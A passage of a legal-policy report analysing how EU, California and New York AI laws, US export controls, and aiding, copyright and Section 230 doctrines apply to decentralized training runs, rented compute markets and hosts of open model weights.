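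According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The office says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Amendments adopted this year delayed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

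### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the definition includes the word "initiated", a startup that coordinates a run can't avoid it by pointing out that strangers' computers did the work. The definition also covers a person who *intends* to use that much computation, so a coordinator could fall under it from the first day of a run.

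Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them (Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). A startup that coordinated a run above the threshold would have duties under the act but wouldn't face these penalties for ignoring them.

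New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version closely follows California's law in many respects. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large frontier developers must also file disclosure statements and pay toward the cost of administering the law, according to BillTrack50. This comes closer to a registration duty than anything in California's act. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

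Either state law could end up in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Two real runs and the thresholds

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating the computation used to train an ordinary large language model:

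C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²². For Covenant-72B, C is about 4.8 × 10²³.

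| Threshold | What it triggers | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ | EU duties for general-purpose models | 60% of the threshold | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | EU duties for models with systemic risk | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 10²⁶ | California's and New York's laws | 0.06% | 0.5% |

The guidelines allow a 30% error in such estimates, which would not move either model across a threshold. INTELLECT-1 therefore probably falls outside the EU rules. But the 10²³ threshold is only indicative, and the Commission can treat a model below it as general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

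Covenant-72B is well over the threshold, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the figure was still 10²³ in July. Covenant AI organized the run and released the model in March 2026, so it is probably the provider, and the AI Office can now enforce the rules against it. Because the license is open, Covenant owes only the copyright policy and the summary of training text. It is best placed to write the summary because its team chose the text.

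The American laws set much higher thresholds. A 72-billion-parameter run would need about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, some 210 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Epoch AI estimated that growth on that scale is possible.

### Can developers avoid a threshold by splitting up a run?

Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that developers could divide a run among enough data centers to stay under a threshold at each one. This is a serious problem for rules that make a data center identify its large customers, the essay's main example. It is much less of a problem for the three laws described here, because they count the computation behind the whole model. Under the EU guidelines, developers who average several sets of weights into one model must add up the computation used to train them all. DiLoCo averages weights,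 so every site's work counts toward a single total under the EU's systemic-risk test.

Splitting a run can still hide it. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and note that INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the gaps to disguise the pattern. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that they are less worried about the largest models because only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train one. According to the article, reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, could make training harder to monitor.

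A training run open to strangers is hard to hide because its coordinator has to advertise for contributors and tell them what to do. A single organization could more easily hide a run by renting machines from several cloud companies, but a regulator that discovered such a run would have little trouble deciding whom to hold responsible.

### A run large enough to break all three laws

Suppose a startup coordinates a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times as many as Covenant-72B's run used. Independent programmers wrote the open-source training software. Token holders vote on the budget and the training text, and several thousand people each contribute a machine. The startup releases the weights worldwide without notifying the Commission or publishing a transparency report. The table shows how far each theory from the earlier cases would reach.

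| | Failure to register or report | Control | Inducement | Membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Yes in the EU; little penalty in the US if it is small | Yes, while it can direct or stop the run | Only if others break the law | Rarely needed |
| Software authors | No | Only if they can change software in use | Possible in copyright | Only if they join the group |
| Token voters | Only as a group | Only as a group, if their votes are binding | Unlikely | The best theory, but unsettled |
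| Contributor of one machine | No | No | No | Weak, unless paid in voting tokens |

**Failure to register or report.** None of these laws requires permission to train a model, but the EU comes close to requiring registration for the largest ones. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the duty can arise before training ends. The coordinator of an open run chooses the size of the model and the amount of text, so it can calculate the total in advance without knowing how many people will join.

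The AI Office could easily prove a violation by estimating the computation and checking its own files, much as the CFTC could check whether Ooki DAO had registered. The same theory does little against a startup in the United States, because California fines only large developers and New York requires disclosure statements only from large developers.

The other participants have no such duty of their own. The programmers neither trained the model nor released it. A contributor helped train it, but California's definition requires a person to have used, or to intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The guidelines estimate computation from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By that method, a contributor who ran eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at half their peak speed would supply 8 × (8.64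 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 3.4 × 10²² operations, about one three-thousandth of California's threshold.

**Control.** Napster was held responsible for its users' copyright infringement because it could police them and profited from the infringement. The Commodity Exchange Act makes people who control a company liable for some of its violations. California's AI law has no similar rule for training, and uses common control mainly to decide which companies' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. The EU's law comes closer, because its definition of a provider includes someone who "has" a model developed. A foundation that hired the startup to train the model and then released it under its own name would be the provider.

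Control is therefore most useful as evidence of who the coordinator is. A startup that picks the training text, sets the schedule and can halt the run will struggle to deny that it trained the model. The programmers have control only if they can change the software that contributors are running, and publishing code that anyone can copy and alter does not give them that power. Token voters collectively have control if the startup must follow their votes. A single contributor does not, because the run will continue if they withdraw their machine.

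Control over payments is a harder case. Bittensor's keyholders could have disrupted Covenant-72B by changing the rules for rewards, but they did not choose its training text or release the model. They would not fit the EU's definition of a provider, however much power they had over the contributors' income.

Under the Grokster ruling, someone who encourages people to break the law with a product is liable for **inducement** when they do. The startup has not induced its contributors to violate any of the three AI laws, because lending it a computer breaks none of them. The theory fits the programmers better. If they advertised their software as a way to train huge models without telling regulators, and a company used it that way, they would have encouraged a violation. But the Supreme Court took inducement from patent and copyright law, and a court could not simply add it to an AI statute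 whose penalties fall on developers or providers.

Copyright's inducement theory would reach a decentralized training run. Programmers who promoted their software for training on pirated books could be liable if users did so and the copying was unlawful. Since the Cox ruling, merely knowing about the infringement would not make them liable. Token holders who voted to use a pirated collection would be more exposed to liability than those who voted only on the budget, though no court seems to have considered such a vote.

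**Membership.** Token voters have no individual duties under these laws, so a government would have to show that they belong to an organization that has them. The Ooki ruling supports treating the group as an association, and the EU's phrase "other body" might cover it too. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of "person" includes associations, but California's definitions don't specify whether a "person" can be one. The startup's owners would normally not be liable, because the company's debts are its own.

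Contributors' liability is harder to determine and may depend on how the run pays them. A volunteer who receives nothing is not a co-owner of a business for profit, and being paid for work does not usually make someone a partner. But if the run pays in voting tokens, every contributor becomes a token holder. The *Sarcuni* ruling suggests that a holder who never voted could owe an organization's entire debt. A contributor might then owe part of a €15 million fine for failure to file a notice that only the startup had the information to file. Commissioner Mersinger's objection to punishing voters applies even more strongly to these contributors. A coordinator can reduce the risk by paying contributors in ordinary money or non-voting tokens.

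### If the coordinator is only a smart contract

Now suppose an immutable smart contract replaces the startup. It assigns the text, accepts or rejects contributors' work and pays them. Its designers have destroyed their keys. The contract is neither a person nor a body, so it can't be a provider or a frontier developer, and a regulator would have to find someone else.

California's law might still reach whoever launched the contract, because that person "initiated" the training. The designers would answer that they never "used" the computation strangers supplied. Even if they lost that argument, they might never owe a transparency report, because the duty arises only when a developer makes the model available to others. Sharing the model mainly to develop it does not count, so contributors could pass the weights among themselves without triggering the duty. If a contributor later published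 the finished model, the designers could say they had not released it.

In the EU, that contributor might become the provider by publishing the model under their own name, although they supplied only a fraction of the work. If the weights appeared anonymously, the Commission would have to argue that the collaborative was the provider. It would then face the CFTC's problem of notifying a group with no officers, but without a help chat box like the one the CFTC used.

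The designers would no longer have control, and the Fifth Circuit's ruling shows how much that can matter. Inducement liability depends on the promoters' intent, so it could still apply without control, but only if someone else committed a violation. The Dutch court held Pertsev responsible for a design he could no longer change, but his conviction depended on stolen money and on what he knew about it. Membership would be hard to prove if the contributors had nothing to vote on. If token holders could change the contract, however, Judge Orrick's reasoning about Ooki DAO's keys would apply to them.

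A run like this would be hard to build. Scoring contributions the way Covenant's validator did takes far more computation than a blockchain can handle, so someone has to operate the machines that do it. Covenant's team also changed its plan during the run, whereas an immutable contract could make only the adjustments its designers had foreseen. Kryś and colleagues describe the goal of having contributors check one another's work with cryptographic proofs. For now, a regulator could look for whoever chooses the text, runs the scoring machines or publishes the model.

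By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of "frontier developer", considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The state could clarify the definition by counting a person who launches a run as its developer even if others supply the computers and the launcher later gives up control. That would settle who owes the duties, but a small developer would still face no fine under the act unless the legislature also changed the penalties.

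## Which theories would reach networks that rent out computing power and run models?

Training a model rarely breaks the law, but a criminal can use a finished model in a crime, for example to write messages to fraud victims. Whoever supplied the computing power has helped, perhaps without knowing it. In these networks, a company or DAO runs the market, and node operators own the machines and run strangers' jobs. American courts are unlikely to hold either liable merely for serving a criminal, but the company is at much greater risk if it gives the criminal special help. Since November 2026, large suppliers outside the United States have also needed to know whether they are serving Chinese companies.

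### Serving a known wrongdoer

The most obvious theory is aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for it in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. They alleged that the companies knew the Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove the group.

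The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, which had given the group the same service as everyone else and had no closer link to the attack. The opinion said liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI).

The Court left room for cases in which a business provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. It cited *Direct Sales*, in which a drug company kept filling a doctor's enormous morphine orders. A large order for AI chips would be much weaker evidence, because it has many lawful explanations.

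Copyright owners have faced a similar obstacle since the Cox ruling, because they must prove that a provider induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), the ruling will probably protect AI tools with substantial lawful uses, but not a company that builds workflows specifically for unauthorized copying. A market that can close accounts and takes a percentage of each rental still risks vicarious liability.

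However, fraud victims would usually sue under state law, which can be less favorable to providers. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary transactions can amount to aiding a customer's wrongdoing if the bank actually knows they are assisting a specific wrong. The court found that the complaint had not adequately alleged such knowledge. A warning that names one customer and one fraud could therefore matter a lot in a California court, even if the provider did nothing unusual.

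### What further help would be enough

Two federal prosecutions of conventional companies suggest where criminal liability begins. Backpage was a classified advertising site that the Justice Department seized in 2018. Its employees edited prostitution ads to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial.

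The department charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Four days into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. A dropped case sets no precedent, and UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so a weak theory can still be expensive for a provider.

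Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around the crime. A company running a computing market would look more like Backpage if it helped a customer adjust a model to get past a bank's fraud filters, or advised the customer to open a new account after a complaint. Advertising that the market asks for no identification is more ambiguous, since many lawful customers want privacy. A prosecutor could still use it to support other evidence of intent, much as the plaintiffs in Grokster used the lack of filters.

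Node operators have little opportunity to give this kind of help because, in most markets, the software sends them jobs on standard terms and they may never communicate with the customer. An operator who privately agreed to help a criminal would be an ordinary accomplice, regardless of the network's design.

### The licensing theory

The jury convicted Storm under a law against unlicensed money transmission. American law has no general license for selling computing power, so a market that rents out chips without registering breaks no equivalent rule. For the same reason, the CFTC's theory against Ooki DAO would not reach such a market.

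Payments are a possible exception. Some markets collect a customer's tokens and pass them on to node operators. The Treasury's regulations generally exempt businesses that move money only as part of selling another service. But the part of section 1960 that prosecutors used against Storm covers knowingly moving criminal money whether or not the business had to register, so a prosecutor might argue that the exemption is irrelevant.

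This would be a stretch against a market that only paid for real work, but more plausible if launderers used the market to pay themselves. A thief could list a machine, rent it under another name with stolen tokens, and describe the payments as income from computing. A company that knew of the scheme and kept processing the payments would be moving criminal money in much the way section 1960 forbids.

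### Proposals to identify customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts (Justia, 2024). Banks already have a similar duty to check who their customers are. The department relied partly on IEEPA, the same emergency powers act that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash.

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning basic computing resources that customers rent over the internet. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes free trials and requires that customers can run software "that is not predefined". In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues note that the definition also covers proxy services and content delivery networks.

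Akash and io.net seem to fit this definition, because their customers decide what to run. A network that only answers prompts with preloaded models seems to fall outside it, although a criminal could use either kind. It is also unclear who would count as the provider in a market that no company runs. If each node operator did, even someone renting out one spare machine would have to verify their customers' identities.

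An identification rule would add to existing law by letting a regulator penalize a provider for failing to check customers' identities, without proving that any customer had committed a crime or that the provider had intended to help. It would also give investigators a record connecting a job to a person, which is probably more useful because it could lead them to the criminal. The record would be only as reliable as the documents customers provide, and criminals can buy stolen ones.

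A market that checked every customer would no longer be permissionless for customers, though anyone could still supply machines. A company could put the check on its website, but customers might bypass it by using the protocol directly, as some Tornado Cash users did.

The proposal was not final in March 2025, when AGORA collected its copy, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Congress has considered narrower measures. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The House has also voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the rental of chips through the cloud, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

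Voluntary reporting would help a company that already suspects a customer, but it would do little in a market where nobody knows who the customers are.

### The rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years its export rules did not stop them from renting the same chips elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to those rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

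BIS first tightened the conditions on some chip sales to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a January rule that requires exporters to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and requires the importer in China to vet its customers. A buyer who put the chips on a permissionless market would find it very hard to meet these conditions.

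A broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when a party has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center supplying a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

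The rule attaches the duty to the chips rather than the rental, so BIS narrowed its old position without abandoning it. The owner or operator of an overseas data center may also need a license if the data center starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face possible export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

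The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Someone in Malaysia who wants to buy advanced chips and rent them out through a network may therefore need a license before finding any customers.

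### Could a permissionless market comply?

The rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For most AI chips, TPP is the peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

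A node operator with eight H100s would reach only about 1% of the threshold, even if all its customers were Chinese. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so closely that they operate as one, spreading work among themselves and keeping copies of the same data.

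A market that matches one customer with one machine doesn't obviously meet that description. A network that spreads customers' requests among its nodes comes closer, as does a training run in which every site keeps a copy of the same model. Today's runs are too small for this to matter much. Covenant-72B used contributions from at most 20 participants a round. If each had eight B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, the total was about 5.8 million TPP, which would have been less than half the threshold even if a Chinese company had organized the run.

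A larger network that did count as linked would struggle to comply. The rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them, but a permissionless market may have only a customer's wallet address. Ignorance is also a weaker defense here than in a copyright case. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

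A company that runs a market could verify large customers and limit how much anyone else may rent. Limits alone would not work, because one customer can open many wallets. If no company runs the market, the duty would fall mainly on the owners of the chips, who know the least about the customers. They could refuse unverified customers, if the software lets them, or leave the network.

Enforcement is therefore most likely to start with commercial data centers that rent out hundreds of chips through these markets. They have addresses, and they need to keep buying chips from suppliers who obey American export rules. The rule seems not to cover chips that have never left the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could use that process to clarify when a network of small suppliers counts as linked.

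### Node operators and Tornado Cash relayers

Node operators resemble the relayers who submitted Tornado Cash withdrawals. Both handle strangers' requests for a fee, and both can refuse a request but cannot stop someone else from accepting it. When prosecutors charged Storm with conspiracy, they treated relayers as participants in the business, which might worry anyone paid to keep a network running.

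But relayers worked for a service whose purpose was to hide where money came from, and criminals used it heavily. Renting out a computer has no such connection to crime. A node operator who agrees to run jobs has not agreed to help with any particular crime, so prosecutors would need evidence of a separate agreement to do that.

Relayers and people who rent out computing power also differ in what they can learn. A relayer saw the address that would receive the money, but not which deposit it came from. Someone who rents out a whole machine may be able to examine the job, although the customer's data could be private and most operators have no reason to look. If a network splits a model among several machines, each operator handles only intermediate results. Some newer chips can also encrypt a job so that the machine's owner can't read it.

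Sanctions worked on relayers because the government had published a list. Once Tornado Cash was on it, relayers didn't have to judge whether a customer was a criminal, and most of the largest stopped permanently. The Treasury can't list every fraudster, but it does list some criminals' wallets, and it can fine Americans for dealing with the owners without proving that the Americans knew who they were. An American node operator who takes payment from a listed wallet faces a clearer legal risk than one who unknowingly runs a model for a thief. Compute markets could reduce that risk by screening wallets before assigning jobs.

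### A fraud ring rents 40 chips

Suppose a fraud ring uses a market's website to rent 40 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. It loads an open model to write messages to romance scam victims. Five node operators supply eight chips each. The ring pays the market's company $19,200 at the start of each ten-day period, or $172,800 in all. The company keeps 10% and passes on the rest. On day 30, police trace victims' money to the market and send the company the ring's wallet address and copies of the messages, but the company does nothing.

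| Party | What it knew | What it earned | What it could block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Nothing specific until day 30, then the wallet and the fraud | $17,280, including $11,520 after the warning | The ring's account |
| Token holders, if any | Only what the company or others told them | A share of the fees, if the rules provide one | Nothing without a vote |
| Each node operator | Probably only that a customer was using the chips | $31,104 | Its own eight chips |

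The company would probably not be liable for the first 30 days. After that, victims could argue under California law that the company had actual knowledge of a specific fraud and kept assisting it. The company would answer that computing power was too small a part of the scheme to count as substantial help, and might invoke the immunity that federal law gives websites for other people's content. A prosecutor would need evidence that the company wanted the fraud to succeed, and inaction alone would rarely be enough.

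Prosecutors could instead focus on the payments. A federal money laundering law, section 1957, makes it a crime to knowingly take part in a transaction of more than $10,000 in the proceeds of certain crimes, including wire fraud, if the money moves through a financial institution. If the ring paid with victims' money through a cryptocurrency exchange, and the company knew where the money came from, each $19,200 payment after the warning could violate section 1957. The node operators had no warning, and each received only $3,456 at a time, which is below the $10,000 threshold.

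The node operators would therefore be safe unless they learned more. An operator who read the messages, recognized the fraud and asked the ring for a higher price to keep quiet would lose the main defense of having treated the ring like any other customer.

If a DAO ran the market without a company, police might post their warning on its forum. Token holders who voted to keep serving the wallet would leave a permanent public record of their decision, and perhaps of what they knew. If the rental contract were immutable, token holders could not block the ring, and each node operator would have to decide alone whether to serve it.

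Blocking the wallet would do little to stop the ring, which could open another within minutes. The ring could also easily rent forty chips from an ordinary cloud company, which might know the ring's name or at least have a payment record that leads to it. A market could probably do the most for the victims by keeping records that help police find the ring.

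## Which theories would reach those who host model weights for anyone to download?

A fraud ring that loses its rented chips can download the same open model and run it elsewhere, so governments may also try to control who publishes the weights. Company-run sites such as Hugging Face are the easiest to reach because, like Napster, they keep an index, issue accounts and can block access to files. People who share a model over BitTorrent are more like Grokster's users, since each holds a copy that nobody else can recall. No general American law makes a host remove a model because people misuse it. The best-known removals followed copyright complaints, pressure from payment companies or bad publicity. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but it is unclear whether the ban covers weights on their own.

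### Three ways to publish a model

A company repository, such as Hugging Face or the image-model site Civitai, stores the files its users upload. Visitors search a catalog, and the company can delete a file or close an account. It has more control than Napster did, because Napster never held the songs.

BitTorrent has no central store of files. The publisher posts a short link containing a hash, a fingerprint of the file. A user's program finds other computers that have the file, downloads pieces from several of them, and uploads pieces to others at the same time. IPFS also finds files by their hashes. On either system, a file remains available as long as one reachable computer keeps sharing it. The French company Mistral lawfully released models in 2023 by posting BitTorrent links on social media.

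Arweave, a blockchain storage network, is meant to keep files permanently. An uploader pays once, and the network uses the fee to reward storage operators over many years. Nobody can delete a file from the whole network, but each operator can refuse to store it. Most people read the files through gateways, websites that can block access to a file.

| | Company repository | BitTorrent or IPFS | Permanent storage |
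| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds copies | The company | Everyone sharing the file | Paid storage operators |
| Who can remove the file | The company | Each person, for their own copy | Each operator, for its own copy |
| What might identify the uploader | Account records | An internet address | The wallet that paid |
| Closest earlier case | Napster | Grokster's users | Tornado Cash's pools and relayers |

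People who share an infringing model could be direct infringers, as Grokster's users were. Authors suing Meta say it uploaded pirated books to strangers while downloading them through BitTorrent. Judge Chhabria, who also ruled on Lido DAO, let them add a contributory infringement claim on March 25, 2026, hours after the Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Cox*. According to Ritti and Whitford's *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (2026), Meta argues that uploading is inherent in the protocol and that fair use covers it. If the authors win, anyone who downloads an infringing model through BitTorrent could be liable for distributing it.

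A model is easier to trace than a music collection, because investigators who know its hash can join the swarm and record the IP address of everyone sharing it. Large models are also harder to keep in circulation, because fewer people will store them. At two bytes per weight, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes, as much as 36,000 songs of 4 megabytes each. But many harmful image tools are small add-on files that let an existing model draw a particular person, and they are nearly as easy to share as an album.

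Sites that list BitTorrent links are a better target for enforcement than the people sharing files. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held the operator of isoHunt liable for inducing infringement, even though his site stored none of the films. For permanent storage, the closest equivalents to these sites are the gateways, which resemble the Tornado Cash website.

### What repositories have removed

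Hosts have sometimes removed models for reasons unrelated to the law. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board, after researchers objected.

Other takedowns followed legal complaints. Hugging Face's public *takedown-notices* folder includes a July 2024 complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance. It also includes 2022 complaints from Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, and from NovelAI, whose image model had leaked the month before its complaint. Copyright notices did not stop Meta's LLaMA model from spreading in 2023 after someone posted it on BitTorrent. Meta could send notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, but it had no company to notify about the BitTorrent swarm.

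Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that within two months users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. When a reporter sent Hugging Face a list of such models that July, the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Napster's users had also moved to rival services, but Hugging Face was a well-known company whose staff could have deleted the files.

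The problem is larger with Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets visitors run a model in their browser. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces would edit a photo of a woman to undress her when given a six-word prompt. The group also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found that only 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced and none checked the requests. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cited these findings and asked Hugging Face to explain its reported statement that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the platform.

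Napster made a similar argument about its architecture but still had to improve its filters. Hugging Face could at least test popular Spaces, as AI Forensics did, without filtering every request.

### When a host has to remove something

Under the 1998 safe harbor, a host can avoid damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes the infringing material after a valid notice. Hugging Face takes these notices by email. According to ConductAtlas's *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, if the uploader objects, the copyright owner has 14 business days to sue before the company may restore the file. The safe harbor may matter more to a repository than to an internet provider. Ritti and Whitford report that the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the Cox ruling protects only internet providers that do not host or copy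 infringing material.

A notice aimed at a model's weights raises another problem, because courts disagree about whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In 2024 US District Judge William Orrick let artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work in mathematical form. In November 2025 the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the training images. The same month, a Munich court held that a model able to reproduce song lyrics did contain copies of them. A repository that receives a notice will usually find it safer to delete the file than to judge whether the weights contain copies.

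The US Take It Down Act sets a clearer deadline but covers less material. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, after the person shown reports that it was published without consent. Hugging Face lets developers display sample images beside a model, so the act could require the company to delete a sample, but it would not require deleting the model that made the sample, because weights are not an image of anyone.

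The EU's Digital Services Act covers more than images. A host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly. But according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the act sets no fixed deadline for removal and puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms. The paper found that most sexual deepfakes are on small, often offshore sites.

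In July 2026 France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). But on December 2 the Commission sent its formal information requests about "nudification" apps to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta.

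Those requests coincided with the new ban in the EU's AI Act. The ban forbids supplying or using an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban also covers general image generators unless they have adequate safeguards, and the act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply.

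The ban applies to AI *systems*, and weights are only one part of a system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, considers it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. But someone who fine-tunes an open model to undress people counts as a provider, and Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that a person who removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the modified system. The ban applies much more clearly to a Space than to a weight file, because a Space is a working tool. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, and could use the guidelines to settle what a repository must do.

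A more direct approach is to ban the model file. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it an offense to possess or supply an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a law would reach repositories, BitTorrent users and storage operators, although prosecutors would still have to find them.

### Whether Section 230 protects a host

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people can rarely sue a website over what its users post. It does not block federal criminal charges, copyright claims or certain sex trafficking suits.

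A repository has a good argument that Section 230 gives it immunity from most state-law claims over weights its users upload, because those weights look like information provided by someone else. Section 230 also protects users of online services, so it might cover someone who reshares another person's model. No court seems to have decided either question.

A hosted tool is a harder case. A lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal about suits over the chatbot Grok observed that technology companies have successfully argued that they were hosting users' content, not generating it. In a Hugging Face Space, a user writes the program and a visitor types the request, but Hugging Face's computers may generate the image. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Hugging Face could say that it supplied only neutral computing power, but a plaintiff would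 answer that no unlawful image existed until that computing power produced it.

The company that trained a model has the weakest claim to immunity because it helped create whatever the model produces. Some courts have also allowed claims over a product's dangerous design to proceed, reasoning that such claims do not treat the company as a publisher.

### Advertising a model for an unlawful use

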